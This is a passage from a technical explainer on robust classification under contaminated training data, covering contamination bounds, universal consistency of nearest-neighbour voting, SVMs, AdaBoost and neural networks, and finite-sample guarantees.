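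One of those 82 labels is false, but it cannot be identified from the data. Trusting them all is far better than distrusting them all, so the best policy is to trust them and decide the contested input with a fair coin toss. The expected error is then half of the contested input's 9% plus the hidden input's full 10%, or 14.5%. As the number of ordinary inputs grows and each becomes rarer, the expected error approaches 15%, which is 1.5ε.

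A learner that knows the input distribution would notice that the hidden input should appear ten times as often as it does. It could then guess at random there too, which brings the error down to 4.5% + 5% = 9.5%. Blanc shows that a clean sample of unlabelled inputs, if somewhat larger than the labelled sample, can replace full knowledge of the distribution. The unlabelled data help here because nobody has tampered with them, whereas researchers usually value such data for being cheap.

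Blanc's learner for a known distribution uses this evidence to estimate, for each candidate rule, how much corruption the adversary would have needed to produce the observed data if that rule were true. Labels that contradict the rule count as evidence of corruption, and so do inputs that appear more often than the known distribution predicts. The learner then looks for a randomised classifier whose error against each candidate is no larger than the corruption that candidate requires. The true rule requires at most ε, so the classifier's error against it is at most ε, up to a small term that shrinks with more data.

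#### Heavy inputs

Deterministic classifiers can split many light inputs between the two labels, so heavy inputs are again the only obstacle for them. If the contested 20% consists of 2,000 equally common inputs and one coin toss permanently fixes the label of each, the total error will usually lie between 9.6% and 10.4%. If a single input makes up the whole 20%, the single toss gives an error of either 0% or 20%. Heavy inputs are rare among photographs, which rarely repeat exactly, but common in data from a form with a few tick boxes.

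#### Why the learner needs majority votes

ERM picks a rule from the class. A randomised version might pick at random among several such rules, but this is not enough to reach the figures in the table. Blanc proves this with a class in which each rule gives label 1 to exactly one input. Suppose there are ten inputs and ten such rules, and the input that the true rule labels 1 never occurs in the clean data. The clean examples then cover only the other nine inputs, all with label 0. With ε = 10%, the adversary adds copies of the tenth input, also with label 0, so that all ten inputs look alike.

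Every rule in the class assigns label 1 to some input, and the learner cannot tell which input is safe to label 1. However the learner spreads its choice over the ten rules, its error is at least 10% for some true rule. The best possible guarantee is 5.6%. In a majority vote among three different rules from the class, no input gets more than one vote for label 1, so the vote assigns label 0 everywhere and makes no errors on the clean data.

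#### No learner is best against everything

ERM achieves the lowest error possible for a deterministic classifier against malicious noise, replacement and chosen label flips. No single randomised learner achieves the lowest error possible with randomisation against all three. Blanc's proof rests on a dataset in which every example has the same input and two thirds of the labels are 1.

Suppose two thirds of the labels in a dataset are 1 and the rest are 0. If the true label is 1 and malicious noise corrupted the data at a rate of one third, the optimal guarantee allows an error of 25%, so the classifier must answer 1 at least 75% of the time. If instead the true label is 0 and an adversary flipped two thirds of the labels, the optimal guarantee allows an error of two thirds, so the classifier may answer 1 at most two thirds of the time. No single probability satisfies both conditions, so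 a learner has a worse than optimal guarantee against some kinds of corruption unless it is designed for the kind that occurs. Blanc's learner for malicious noise is a reasonable compromise, since its error is at most 1.5ε against both replacement and chosen label flips.

### Whether a computer can find the classifier

The figures so far are what a learner could achieve with unlimited computing time. Blanc's learners for malicious noise and label flips are practical in the sense that they only need to run an ERM solver a moderate number of times and combine the results. For replacement with a known input distribution, Blanc proved that a classifier with error ε exists but had no efficient way to find it.

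Five months later, *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* supplied one. In each round, the algorithm takes a weighted majority vote of the candidate rules. It then shifts weight towards the rules against which this vote errs by more than the estimated corruption can explain. The final classifier picks one of the rounds' votes at random. A general theorem about such updates bounds this classifier's average error against every candidate, including the true rule, so the algorithm never has to identify the true rule.

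This algorithm still needs an ERM solver. ERM is NP-hard in the worst case even for linear classifiers, which split the inputs with a straight boundary, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* gives a second algorithm that doesn't need an ERM solver. It requires that low-degree polynomials can approximate the rules in the class and that the clean inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a normal distribution. Earlier efficient methods for this setting guaranteed 2ε at best, and the new one reaches ε plus a tolerance τ that the user chooses.

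The running time grows very fast as the tolerance τ shrinks. For a linear classifier with normally distributed inputs, it is the number of input features raised to a power of roughly 1/τ². At a tolerance of 10 percentage points, that power is around 100 before constants, so the result settles a theoretical question but does not give a usable program.

Computing time also affects the comparison between corruption that hits examples at random and corruption where the adversary chooses which examples to hit. Blanc and colleagues found that the gap is modest when a learner has to work for every input distribution. If an efficient learner achieves error a under malicious noise, another efficient learner achieves about (1−ε)a + ε under replacement at the same ε. This is the error of a learner that is wrong at rate a on the clean examples that survive and wrong on all of those that the adversary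 removed. At ε = 10%, an a of 11.1% gives 20% and an a of 5.6% gives 15%, which matches the table.

When the learner has to work for only one known distribution, the gap between the rates of malicious noise and replacement contamination that efficient learners can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. For a factor of 100, for example, there is a class of rules that an efficient learner can learn accurately at some rate of malicious noise, but replacement contamination at one hundredth of that rate prevents every efficient learner from reaching even 51% accuracy.

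The advantage comes from contradictions in the data. If the same input appears with both labels, one of the two examples must be false, which reveals something about the adversary's behavior. Such contradictions are harder to avoid for an adversary who cannot choose which examples to corrupt. Blanc and colleagues show that for learners that ignore contradictory pairs, the tolerable rates under malicious noise and replacement differ by at most a factor of about two.

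### Small changes to every example

The contamination fraction ε is the share of examples that are wrong, regardless of how wrong they are. Rounding every measurement therefore causes the same problem as additive noise. If it changes every example slightly, ε = 1, so the mixture bound is infinite and the replacement limit is 200%, even though the data may be almost as good as before.

Some people make images "unlearnable" by adding changes too small for a person to notice, designed so that a neural network trained on the images performs poorly on ordinary ones. If someone alters every photograph in a collection this way, ε = 1 again, and a contamination bound places no limit on the harm.

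The statistician Frank Hampel defined qualitative robustness around 1970, and it covers both large errors in a few examples and small errors in many. It uses the Prokhorov distance to measure how far apart two distributions are. Two distributions are within δ of each other if their examples can be paired so that at most a fraction δ of the pairs differ by more than δ. A learning method is qualitatively robust if a small enough change to the data distribution, measured this way, changes the distribution of the method's results as little as one likes. The same size of change must be small enough for every sample size.

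The contamination bound gives a figure for every ε, while qualitative robustness guarantees only that some amount of change is harmless. It does not specify that amount, which may be tiny.

Consistency can also rule out qualitative robustness. Hable, in *Robustness versus consistency in ill-posed statistical problems*, calls a problem ill-posed if arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can produce large changes in the correct answer. For such a problem, no method can be both consistent and qualitatively robust. Given enough data, a consistent method finds the correct answer for whatever distribution the data come from, so data from a distribution very close to the clean one can lead it to a very different answer.

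Hable states two versions of this theorem. The general version is about estimating a quantity, and it covers classification when the aim is to estimate p(x), the probability of label 1 at each input. The version about risk is closer to the contamination bound, but it applies to regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a label.

A classifier's risk can increase in the same way. Suppose that the greenness reading is continuous and determines the crop exactly. A program rounds all the readings in the training data to two decimal places, and an attacker then adds 1% of examples with unrounded readings and the wrong label. The training labels are now correct for every rounded reading and wrong for every unrounded one.

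A universally consistent learner eventually fits both patterns. On fresh clean data, where practically no reading falls exactly on two decimal places, its risk approaches 100%. Without the rounding, the same attacker could have raised its risk by at most 1.01 percentage points. Finer rounding and fewer planted examples can bring the training distribution as close to the clean one as desired, but the learner's risk still approaches 100%, only with more training examples.

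The attack would barely affect a learner that always averaged over a window of neighbouring readings wide enough to include many rounded ones. But a universally consistent learner cannot use such a fixed window, because whatever the window's width, some true rules vary on a finer scale than it can capture.

Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, found this trade-off in a widely used family of learners. A support vector machine picks the function that minimises the average loss on the training data plus a complexity penalty weighted by a number λ. If λ stays fixed as the sample grows, support vector machines are qualitatively robust under mild conditions, which common choices for classification meet, but they are not robust in this sense if λ shrinks to zero. Hable and Christmann proved this negative result for regression and say that a similar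 proof works for classification with two labels.

The known proofs of universal consistency for support vector machines let the regularization parameter λ shrink to zero. If λ stays fixed, the learner still converges as data accumulate, but to a smoothed rule whose risk is generally higher than the Bayes risk. The user therefore has to accept either an error that more clean data won't remove or a learner that small changes throughout the data can mislead.

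The conflict arises because qualitative robustness requires a single size of change that is safe at every sample size. Hable notes that support vector machines and similar methods remain robust in a weaker sense even when λ shrinks, since at each sample size some amount of change is safe. That amount may fall as the sample grows, so rounding that is harmless with ten thousand examples may matter with ten million.

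## When does more data bring a learner down to the bound?

In the limit from the direct derivation, [R̃(f) − R̃* + ε]/(1−ε), more data can reduce only the excess risk on the mixture, R̃(f) − R̃*. When that term reaches zero, the limit equals the contamination bound. If the term levels off at 10 percentage points with ε = 5%, the limit on the clean excess risk stays at 15.8 points however much data the learner receives, which is three times the contamination bound of 5.3 points.

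A learner is consistent for a distribution if its risk tends to the Bayes risk as the training sample grows, and universally consistent if this holds for every distribution. Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019) distinguish weak and strong versions in *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces*. A learner is weakly consistent if its risk, averaged over all possible training samples, tends to the Bayes risk. It is strongly consistent if its risk tends to the Bayes risk with probability one as a single sample keeps growing.

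Yan and colleagues define universal consistency in the strong sense, but weak consistency is enough for a version of the bound in which the clean excess risk, averaged over training samples, is at most ε/(1−ε) in the limit. Excess risk on the mixture is never negative, so a small average also makes a large excess improbable.

### Why consistency on clean data is not enough

The learner trains on G̃, so it has to be consistent for G̃, which depends on an unknown H. A learner that works well on every plausible clean distribution can still fail on the mixture.

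For example, suppose a learner computes the average greenness of the maize pixels and of the other pixels in its training data, then gives each new pixel the label whose average is closer. Clean maize readings cluster around 0.7 and readings of other crops around 0.3, and the two are equally common. The boundary settles at 0.5, and the classifier makes almost no errors.

Now suppose that 2% of the training examples are correctly labeled pixels of other crops whose greenness was entered as a percentage, 30 instead of 0.30. The average for other crops becomes (0.49 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 30)/0.51 = 1.46, and the boundary moves to 1.08. Every clean reading lies below that, so the classifier labels every clean pixel as maize and gets half of them wrong. The contamination bound for ε = 2% is 2.04 percentage points. More data would not bring the error down to this bound, because it would only make the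 estimate of the wrong average more precise.

Some consistency theorems for support vector machines (SVMs) have the same gap. *On the Influence of the Kernel on the Consistency* (Steinwart, 2001) proves that certain SVMs are consistent if labels are wrong at the same rate for every input. Suppose the clean labels contain no errors. The theorem covers the mixture if an annotator flips 10% of the labels at random, since the error rate is then 10% everywhere, but not if an attacker concentrates the false labels on one kind of input, since the rate then varies. Universal consistency closes this gap because it covers every G̃ that any H can produce.

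#### When a smaller class is enough

Even if ERM is not universally consistent, it reaches the bound when its class has finite VC dimension and contains the clean Bayes rule f*, because with enough data it does about as well as f* on the mixture. For example, if f* is a straight line, ERM over straight lines reaches the bound for every H.

This route requires the learner to minimise training errors. The averaging learner above does not, which is why it fails even though the best boundary, 0.5, was available. ERM over the same boundaries would choose 0.5 and misclassify the 2% of examples that were mistyped.

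The other requirement, that the class contain f*, is an assumption about the clean data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a disc, with label 1 in a central disc that covers half the area and label 0 in the ring around it. The Bayes rule has a circular boundary and makes no errors. The best straight line gets 39% of inputs wrong, with or without contamination, and a larger sample only helps the learner find that line.

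Somewhat more complicated boundaries don't solve the problem in general. Steinwart also proved that SVMs with polynomial kernels, whose boundaries are curves of a limited degree, can behave arbitrarily badly even on simple problems without label noise. A universally consistent learner must be able to draw more complicated boundaries as its sample grows.

### From one neighbour to many

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest training example, so it can draw boundaries of any shape. It still fails because it uses only one label for each prediction. Suppose p(x) = 0.9 everywhere and an annotator flips 10% of the labels at random. The Bayes risk is 10%, so the contamination bound allows a clean risk of at most 21.1%.

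In the mixture, the probability of label 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The classifier copies a single label drawn from the mixture, so it predicts 1 at 82% of inputs and 0 at the other 18%. Its clean risk is 0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 24.4%, which is more than the bound allows.

Most of the nearest-neighbour rule's excess risk would remain without contamination. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi show in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* that, with unlimited data, the rule's risk equals the average of 2p(x)(1−p(x)) for any distribution. On clean data this is 18%, 8 points above the Bayes risk, and the flipped labels add another 6.4 points. The contamination bound allows 11.1 points for damage from corrupt data, but nothing for the excess risk a learner would have on clean data.

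Taking a majority vote among several neighbours reduces the error. The table shows the error in this example as the sample grows without limit while the number of neighbours, k, stays fixed.

| Neighbours that vote (k) | Chance that the vote goes to label 0 | Clean risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 13.5% |
| 11 | 0.7% | 10.5% |

Three neighbours are enough here, but no fixed number is enough for every distribution and every ε. If p(x) = 0.8 everywhere and the annotator flips only 1% of labels, three neighbours leave a clean excess risk of 6.6 points, while the bound is 1.0. Devroye and colleagues prove that for odd k the excess risk in the limit is at most 1/√(ke), where e ≈ 2.718. For 101 neighbours that is 6.0 points. Adding this term to the direct derivation at ε = 5% bounds the clean excess risk at 11.6 points, which is weaker than 5.3 but holds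 for every H.

#### Stone's theorem

The shortfall disappears if k grows with the sample. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, supplied the theorem that makes this precise, and Devroye and colleagues describe it as the first proof of universal consistency for any rule. It has two requirements:

- k must grow without limit, so that the random errors in individual labels average out.
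- k/n, the share of the sample that votes, must shrink to zero, so that the voters lie ever closer to the input in question.

Setting k to roughly the square root of n satisfies both. With 10,000 examples, the 100 nearest vote, which is 1% of the sample, and with a million, the 1,000 nearest vote, which is 0.1%.

This works for every distribution, but the reason is not obvious, because p(x) can vary so sharply that even very close neighbours have different label probabilities. The proof replaces p(x) with a continuous function that differs from it only slightly on average. That function hardly varies within a small neighbourhood, so the vote gives nearly the right answer for it.

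The two functions may still differ a lot at a few inputs. Those few cannot spoil votes everywhere, because any example, clean or planted, can be among the nearest neighbours of only a limited number of others. In the plane, the space around an example can be divided into six wedges of 60 degrees. If two other examples lie in the same wedge, the farther one is closer to the nearer one than to the example at the centre. The central example can therefore be among the k nearest neighbours of at most k others in each wedge, or 6k in total, apart from ties in distance. Spaces of higher dimension need more wedges, but the number depends only on the dimension.

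Stone's theorem covers other rules that take a weighted vote of nearby examples, as long as distant examples lose their influence and no single example keeps a noticeable share of the vote as the sample grows. The same principle applies to a rule that divides the space into a grid of equal cells and predicts the majority label in each cell. The cells have to shrink as the sample grows, but slowly enough that the number of examples per cell keeps rising.

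*Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (2020) recounts that later authors proved the strong version for nearest-neighbour voting under the same two requirements. The rule therefore also meets Yan and colleagues' definition. However, it requires inputs with a finite number of measurements. Hanneke and colleagues point out that nearest-neighbour voting can fail in infinite-dimensional spaces, for instance when each input is an entire curve.

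Their own learner, OptiNet, repairs the one-neighbour rule in a different way. It selects representative examples from the sample that lie at least a certain distance apart, and gives each one the most common label among the training examples closer to it than to any other representative. A new input gets the label of the nearest representative. OptiNet chooses the distance by balancing training errors against the number of representatives, and it is universally consistent in every metric space where any learner is.

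### Support vector machines and boosting

Yan and colleagues name two popular methods as universally consistent: SVMs and AdaBoost with early stopping. Each theorem comes with conditions.

Steinwart (2002), in *Support Vector Machines Are Universally Consistent*, requires a universal kernel, one whose functions can approximate every continuous function on the input space arbitrarily closely. The widely used Gaussian kernel is universal, but polynomial kernels are not. The weight λ of the complexity penalty must also fall at a suitable rate as the sample size n grows. For the Gaussian kernel, Steinwart sets λ = n^(−β) with 0 < β < 1/d, where d is the number of input features.

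With a single feature, λ can be 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples. With ten features, β must be below 0.1, so λ stays above 0.39 with 10,000 examples and above 0.25 with a million. So when there are many features, the classifier's complexity can grow only very slowly.

Steinwart proved convergence in probability, meaning that the chance of the risk exceeding the Bayes risk by any given margin tends to zero. Since risks lie between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to weak consistency. It is weaker than Yan and colleagues' strong definition, but it is enough for the direct derivation.

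AdaBoost builds a classifier that is a weighted vote of simple rules from a base class. In each round, it adds one rule and a weight for that rule, chosen to reduce a loss that grows exponentially as the vote becomes more confidently wrong. Because of the exponential loss, a corrupt example that the vote keeps getting wrong has more and more influence on the choice of later rules. *AdaBoost is Consistent* (Bartlett and Traskin, 2007) cites experiments in which boosting concentrated on outliers and noise as well as on hard cases, and theoretical work showing that it can overfit if it runs for an arbitrarily long time.

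Stopping AdaBoost early fixes this. Bartlett and Traskin proved that its risk tends to the Bayes risk with probability one if the number of rounds is the sample size n raised to a fixed power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, AdaBoost runs for 100 rounds on 10,000 examples and 1,000 rounds on a million. The number of rounds plays a similar role to λ in an SVM, letting the classifier become more complex as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sample does.

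Their theorem requires a base class of finite VC dimension whose weighted combinations can approximate the best possible vote. Half-spaces qualify, as do decision trees with one more leaf than there are input features. Trees with two leaves are enough only when there is a single feature. Each such tree splits on one feature, so a weighted vote of them cannot represent a rule that assigns label 1 exactly when one of two measurements is high and the other is low.

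#### What unbounded inputs change

Steinwart's theorem assumes that all inputs come from a compact set, which for ordinary measurements means a range with fixed limits. Clean data often satisfy this, as a greenness reading might if it always lies between 0 and 1. But the assumption has to hold for G̃, and examples from H can fall anywhere.

The Cauchy values that Yan and colleagues used in some of their SVM simulations have no upper or lower limit. The largest of 500 standard Cauchy draws is typically around 460 in absolute value, and the largest of 50,000 is around 46,000. The inputs leave every fixed range as the sample grows, so Steinwart's theorem does not cover this contamination.

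A user can avoid the restriction by mapping every feature into a fixed range before training, for example by replacing x with x/(1+|x|), which lies between −1 and 1. Different inputs stay different, so the Bayes risk is unchanged, and the theorem then covers any distribution of the original inputs. The formula must be fixed in advance. Dividing every reading by the largest one in the sample also bounds the range, but a single reading of 46,000 would squeeze all the clean readings into a tiny interval near zero.

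| Learner | What must change as n grows | Main conditions | Covers Cauchy contamination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour voting | k grows, k/n shrinks to zero | Finite number of features | Yes |
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | λ shrinks slowly to zero | Inputs within a fixed range | Only after squashing |
| AdaBoost | Rounds grow as a power of n below one | Rich base class of finite VC dimension | Yes |

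### When the two labels tie

Theorem 2 of Yan and colleagues states that a universally consistent learner's clean risk tends to that of the mixture's Bayes rule f̃*. Their convergence argument needs a mixture with almost no ties, meaning inputs where p̃(x) is exactly one half. The theorem omits this condition and is false without it.

The argument is sound if there are no ties. A consistent learner must eventually agree with f̃* on nearly all inputs from the mixture, because each disagreement raises its risk on the mixture. Clean inputs make up at least 1−ε of the mixture, so disagreements on clean inputs must also become rare. In the maize example, a consistent learner's clean risk therefore tends to exactly 20%, whereas the bound allows anything up to 21.3%.

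But ties are unavoidable in the example Yan and colleagues use to show that their bound is sharp, because the corrupt examples exactly cancel the clean majority at every input. With p(x) = 0.9 and ε = 44.4%, out of 100 training examples, 50 are clean with label 1, 5.6 are clean with label 0, and 44.4 are corrupt with label 0.

Every classifier has a risk of 50% on this mixture, so every learner is consistent for it, even one that ignores its data. In nearest-neighbour voting, each neighbour is equally likely to have either label, so for odd k the vote chooses label 1 half the time. The average clean risk is therefore 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50% at every sample size, whereas according to Theorem 2 it should tend to 90%, the clean risk of the mixture's Bayes rule.

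A universally consistent learner can also have a clean risk that never converges. One example is nearest-neighbour voting with k voters plus k^(3/4) extra votes, which go to label 1 when the sample size is even and to label 0 when it is odd. The extra votes become a vanishing share of the total as k grows, so the learner is still universally consistent. But in a tied region the two labels typically differ by only about √k votes, so the extra votes decide the outcome. With 10,000 voters, there are 1,000 extra votes and the typical difference is about 100. On the mixture above, this learner's clean risk alternates between about 10% and about 90% however large the sample gets.

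Neither learner has any excess risk on the mixture, so the direct derivation still caps the clean excess risk at ε/(1−ε), which is 80 points here. Ties don't affect this guarantee, but a user who wants to predict the actual loss has to rule them out.

### Neural networks

Two recent papers prove forms of consistency for neural networks, but neither shows that a network trained in the usual way is a universally consistent classifier.

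*Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (Ghosh, Bose and Das, 2025) studies the architecture behind most language models. Its theorem covers regression with squared error, not classification. That difference alone would not be a serious obstacle, because Devroye and colleagues show that any learner whose estimate of p(x) converges in mean square becomes a consistent classifier if it answers 1 wherever the estimate exceeds one half.

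Other assumptions matter more. The theorem assumes bounded inputs, truncates the network's outputs, and applies to the network that exactly minimises the training error among all networks of the chosen form. It does not cover the gradient-based procedures that people use to train transformers, which may not find that minimum. The paper also uses t for both the number of tokens in an input and the number of terms in the training error. The theorem lets t grow, but longer inputs are not the same as more independent examples.

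As printed, the theorem's conditions also contradict each other when tokens have two or more dimensions. One condition requires a measure of the network class's complexity to grow more slowly than t raised to a power below one, but under the paper's own formula it grows faster than t.

Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, study classifiers directly and are motivated by contaminated data. Classical consistency proofs assume a single best setting of the weights, but in a neural network many settings produce exactly the same classifier. Swapping two hidden units, for example, changes the weights but not the output. Majumdar and colleagues prove that the best-fitting weights approach the set of all weights that reproduce the true label probabilities, and it doesn't matter which member of the set they approach.

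The theorem assumes independent examples, weights confined to a bounded set, and an exact optimum. It also assumes that a network of fixed size can represent the true probabilities exactly. For a learner trained on contaminated data, the true probabilities are those of the mixture, p̃(x), which depend on H. A network that can represent p(x) may be unable to represent p̃(x), and with standard activation functions no network of fixed size can represent every p̃(x) that an adversary could create. The theorem therefore guarantees consistency only for mixtures whose p̃(x) the network can represent.

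Majumdar and colleagues consider three architectures. For multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks, their proof requires inputs of finite average size. It therefore does not cover contamination with Cauchy values, whose tails are so heavy that their average size is infinite. Transformers, the third architecture, do not need this condition because their normalisation layers keep the internal signals within fixed limits.

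The theorem covers ordinary maximum likelihood, although the paper recommends a different loss, the S-divergence, which gives less weight to examples that look like outliers. For the training algorithm, Majumdar and colleagues prove only that if the model's weights stay bounded, any limit they approach is a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. A stationary point can be far worse than the optimum. Their proof also assumes that every training step reduces the loss on the whole sample, which the algorithm does not guarantee because it runs the Adam optimiser on small batches of examples.

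Experiments by Majumdar and colleagues show that training can fall well short of the optimum. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, they trained the same kind of network with nine losses. Three of the networks reached only about 66.9% accuracy, the share of the most common label, and they attribute this to convergence problems. Ordinary cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, reached 73.2% on the same clean labels.

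The direct derivation also covers neural networks, but neither paper shows that R̃(f) − R̃* goes to zero for a network trained by gradient descent on an arbitrary mixture. Anyone who quotes ε/(1−ε) for such a network is assuming this convergence.

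## What does the bound promise at a finite sample size?

A proof of universal consistency shows that a learner's excess risk on the mixture tends to zero, but not how fast. Yan and colleagues write their bound as ε/(1−ε) + O(c(n)). This notation normally implies a known rate, but here c(n) is only a name for the gap between the learner's clean risk and that of the mixture's Bayes rule. They remark that the gap may close at different speeds for different learners. They left this term out when they compared the bound with their simulations, noting that small training samples might require some adjustment.

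### No learner has a guaranteed speed

A better proof could not supply the missing rate. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) write in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, a chapter of their textbook, that learners that approach the Bayes risk at a specified rate for all distributions "do not exist". Steinwart quotes their precise theorem. For any learner and any decreasing sequence a₁, a₂, ... that tends to zero with a₁ ≤ 1/16, there is a distribution with a Bayes risk of zero for which the learner's average risk is at least aₙ at every sample size n.

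The sequence can fall arbitrarily slowly. For example, aₙ = 1/[16(1 + log₁₀(1 + log₁₀ n))] starts at 6.25%, is still 3.1% at a billion examples, and is 2.1% at 10⁹⁹ examples. A universally consistent learner's risk on the corresponding distribution still converges to zero, but no dataset will ever be large enough to show this.

The difficulty comes from rare inputs. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers, with probabilities that fall very slowly, and a coin toss fixes the label of each number once and for all. Any sample misses some numbers, and a learner can only guess their labels, so on average it gets half of them wrong. If the probabilities fall slowly enough, the numbers missing from the sample keep a noticeable share of the total probability for as long as desired. (The theorem needs one set of labels that is bad at every n at once, which takes more work.)

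Even if H equals G, so that the mixture is the clean distribution, the size of c(n) is unknown.

Steinwart concludes that any study of convergence speed has to restrict the distributions it considers. In his example, there is no label noise and the two classes lie a positive distance apart. The convergence speed of his support vector machines then depends only on that distance. However, contamination can remove this restriction, because the learner trains on a mixture of clean and contaminated data, and an attacker can plant examples with either label in the space between the classes.

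Another approach is to ask how fast a learner improves on each distribution separately. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, 2020) motivates this by observing that guarantees for all distributions at once describe only the upper envelope of the possible learning curves. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) completes the classification for noisy labels. It measures excess risk against the best classifier in a given class and shows that the best achievable rate is always one of four: exponential, nearly exponential, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow. Any finite class with at least two classifiers has the exponential rate, so the excess risk is at most a constant times e^(−cn).

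However, c depends on the distribution, which here includes H. Suppose the class contains two classifiers that disagree on most inputs, and an attacker chooses H so that their risks on the mixture differ by 0.1 percentage points. Telling which has the lower risk then takes around a million examples. With a difference of 0.01 points, it takes around a hundred million. Convergence is exponential in both cases, but a user who doesn't know H can't work out from this how many examples are needed.

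### When the contamination depends on the sample size

The limit theorem holds for a fixed H as n grows, but an attacker can choose H knowing roughly how large the dataset is. For each H, there is a sample size beyond which the clean loss stays close to or below ε/(1−ε), but there may be no sample size that works for every H.

An artificial learner shows how badly this can go. It is built from an infinite sequence of distinct inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, ... and a universally consistent learner, such as nearest-neighbour voting with about √n voters. Given n training examples, it counts how many have exactly the input xₙ. If their share is at least ε/2, it assigns label 0 to every input. Otherwise it makes the same predictions as the consistent learner.

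This learner is universally consistent, for three reasons.

1. Under any fixed distribution, the probabilities of distinct inputs add up to at most 1. So at most 4/ε of the listed inputs can have a probability of ε/4 or more (80 inputs if ε = 5%), and beyond some sample size the probability of xₙ is always below ε/4.
2. From then on, the learner assigns 0 everywhere only if the share of xₙ in the sample exceeds its probability by more than ε/4. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value. It puts the chance of such an excess at no more than exp(−nε²/8).
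3. Added up over all n, these chances have a finite total. With probability one, the learner therefore assigns 0 everywhere only finitely often, and after that it is the same as nearest-neighbour voting.

Suppose that the clean input is a continuous measurement and the clean label is always 1, so the Bayes risk is zero. For a sample of size n, the attacker plants copies of xₙ, and can even label them correctly. About εn examples then have the input xₙ, twice as many as the learner needs to see. With ε = 5% and n = 10,000, the chance that the learner sees fewer than it needs is below four in a million. The learner then assigns 0 everywhere and gets every clean example wrong, although the contamination bound is 5.3%. More data do not help, because the attacker uses a later input on the list for each larger sample.

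This does not contradict the limit theorem. If the attacker had stayed with x₁₀₀₀₀, the learner would have assigned 0 everywhere at n = 10,000 and practically never at other sample sizes. The learner is artificial, but it satisfies the definition of universal consistency, so that property alone cannot support a claim about a particular dataset whose attacker knows its size.

### What a class of limited richness adds

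A user can have a guarantee at a known n by choosing the classifier from a class of limited richness. The simplest case is a finite class of M classifiers. For one classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its error rate on n contaminated examples differs from its mixture risk R̃ by ξ or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nξ²). The chance that this happens to any of the M classifiers is at most M times as large. Setting that total equal to δ, the failure probability the user will accept, gives

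ξ = √[ln(2M/δ)/(2n)].

With probability at least 1−δ, every classifier's error rate on the sample is then within ξ of its risk on the mixture, a property called uniform convergence.

Let f₀ be the classifier in the class with the lowest clean risk, and f̂ the one that ERM picks. ERM's choice makes no more errors on the sample than f₀ does. Sampling error can flatter f̂ by ξ and penalise f₀ by ξ, so R̃(f̂) is at most R̃(f₀) + 2ξ. Writing each mixture risk as the weighted average of the risks on G and H, and using the fact that two risks on H differ by at most 1, gives

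R(f̂) − R(f₀) ≤ (ε + 2ξ)/(1−ε).

The following figures are for 1,000 classifiers, 95% confidence and ε = 5%, in percentage points.

| Training examples | Due to contamination, ε/(1−ε) | Due to the finite sample, 2ξ/(1−ε) | Limit on clean risk above the best in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 15.3 | 20.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| 100,000 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
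| No limit | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |

The bound comes within one point of its limit at about 235,000 examples. The number of classifiers, M, matters less than the sample size because it appears only inside a logarithm. With a million classifiers instead of a thousand, the bound at 10,000 examples rises from 10.1 to 11.5 points.

Both earlier problems disappear because ξ depends only on n, M and δ. Its size is known, and it is the same for every H, including one that the attacker chose with the sample size in mind. If an adversary instead replaces examples after seeing the sample, the same argument applied to the original clean data gives 2ε + 2ξ, or 14.6 points at n = 10,000. The randomised learner in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* reduces 2ε to ε but needs more data. Its sample size grows with the fourth power of 1/τ, where τ is the tolerance on top of ε, so halving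 the tolerance takes at least sixteen times as many examples, compared with four times as many for ERM.

Knowing more about the corruption helps more than having extra data. Diochnos uses the same two steps, Hoeffding's inequality and a sum over the class, to analyse labels that flip at random. If the class contains the true rule, ERM brings the clean risk below a target t with probability 1−δ once n is at least 2ln(2M/δ)/[t²(1−2η)²], where η is an upper limit on the flip rate. With 1,000 classifiers, 5% of labels flipped and a target of 1%, that is about 262,000 examples. If H is arbitrary, a clean risk below 5.3% cannot be guaranteed with any number of examples.

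#### Infinite classes

Most classes in use are infinite, such as all straight-line boundaries. The VC dimension d then replaces the logarithm of M, and the sampling error is of order √(d/n). As Hanneke and Moran recount, the worst excess risk over all distributions can fall like 1/√n if the VC dimension is finite, and cannot go to zero otherwise. The reason, given by Devroye and Lugosi (1995), is that if the VC dimension is infinite, then for every n and every learner there is a distribution without label noise that keeps the learner's average risk above a fixed constant.

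Contamination can also slow learning within a class of finite VC dimension d. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) determines, up to constant factors, the smallest achievable excess risk for each value of the lowest risk in the class. The excess is of order d/n if some classifier in the class makes no errors, and of order √(d/n) if the lowest risk is a fixed amount above zero. Planting false labels in clean data can move a problem from the first case to the second. For d = 10 and an excess of one percentage point, ignoring constants, that raises the number of examples needed from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker can therefore cause a permanent loss of up to ε/(1−ε) and also slow the classifier's convergence to that level.

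### The price of a small class

The finite-sample bound compares ERM's choice with the best classifier in the class, not with the Bayes rule. The full limit on the clean excess risk is

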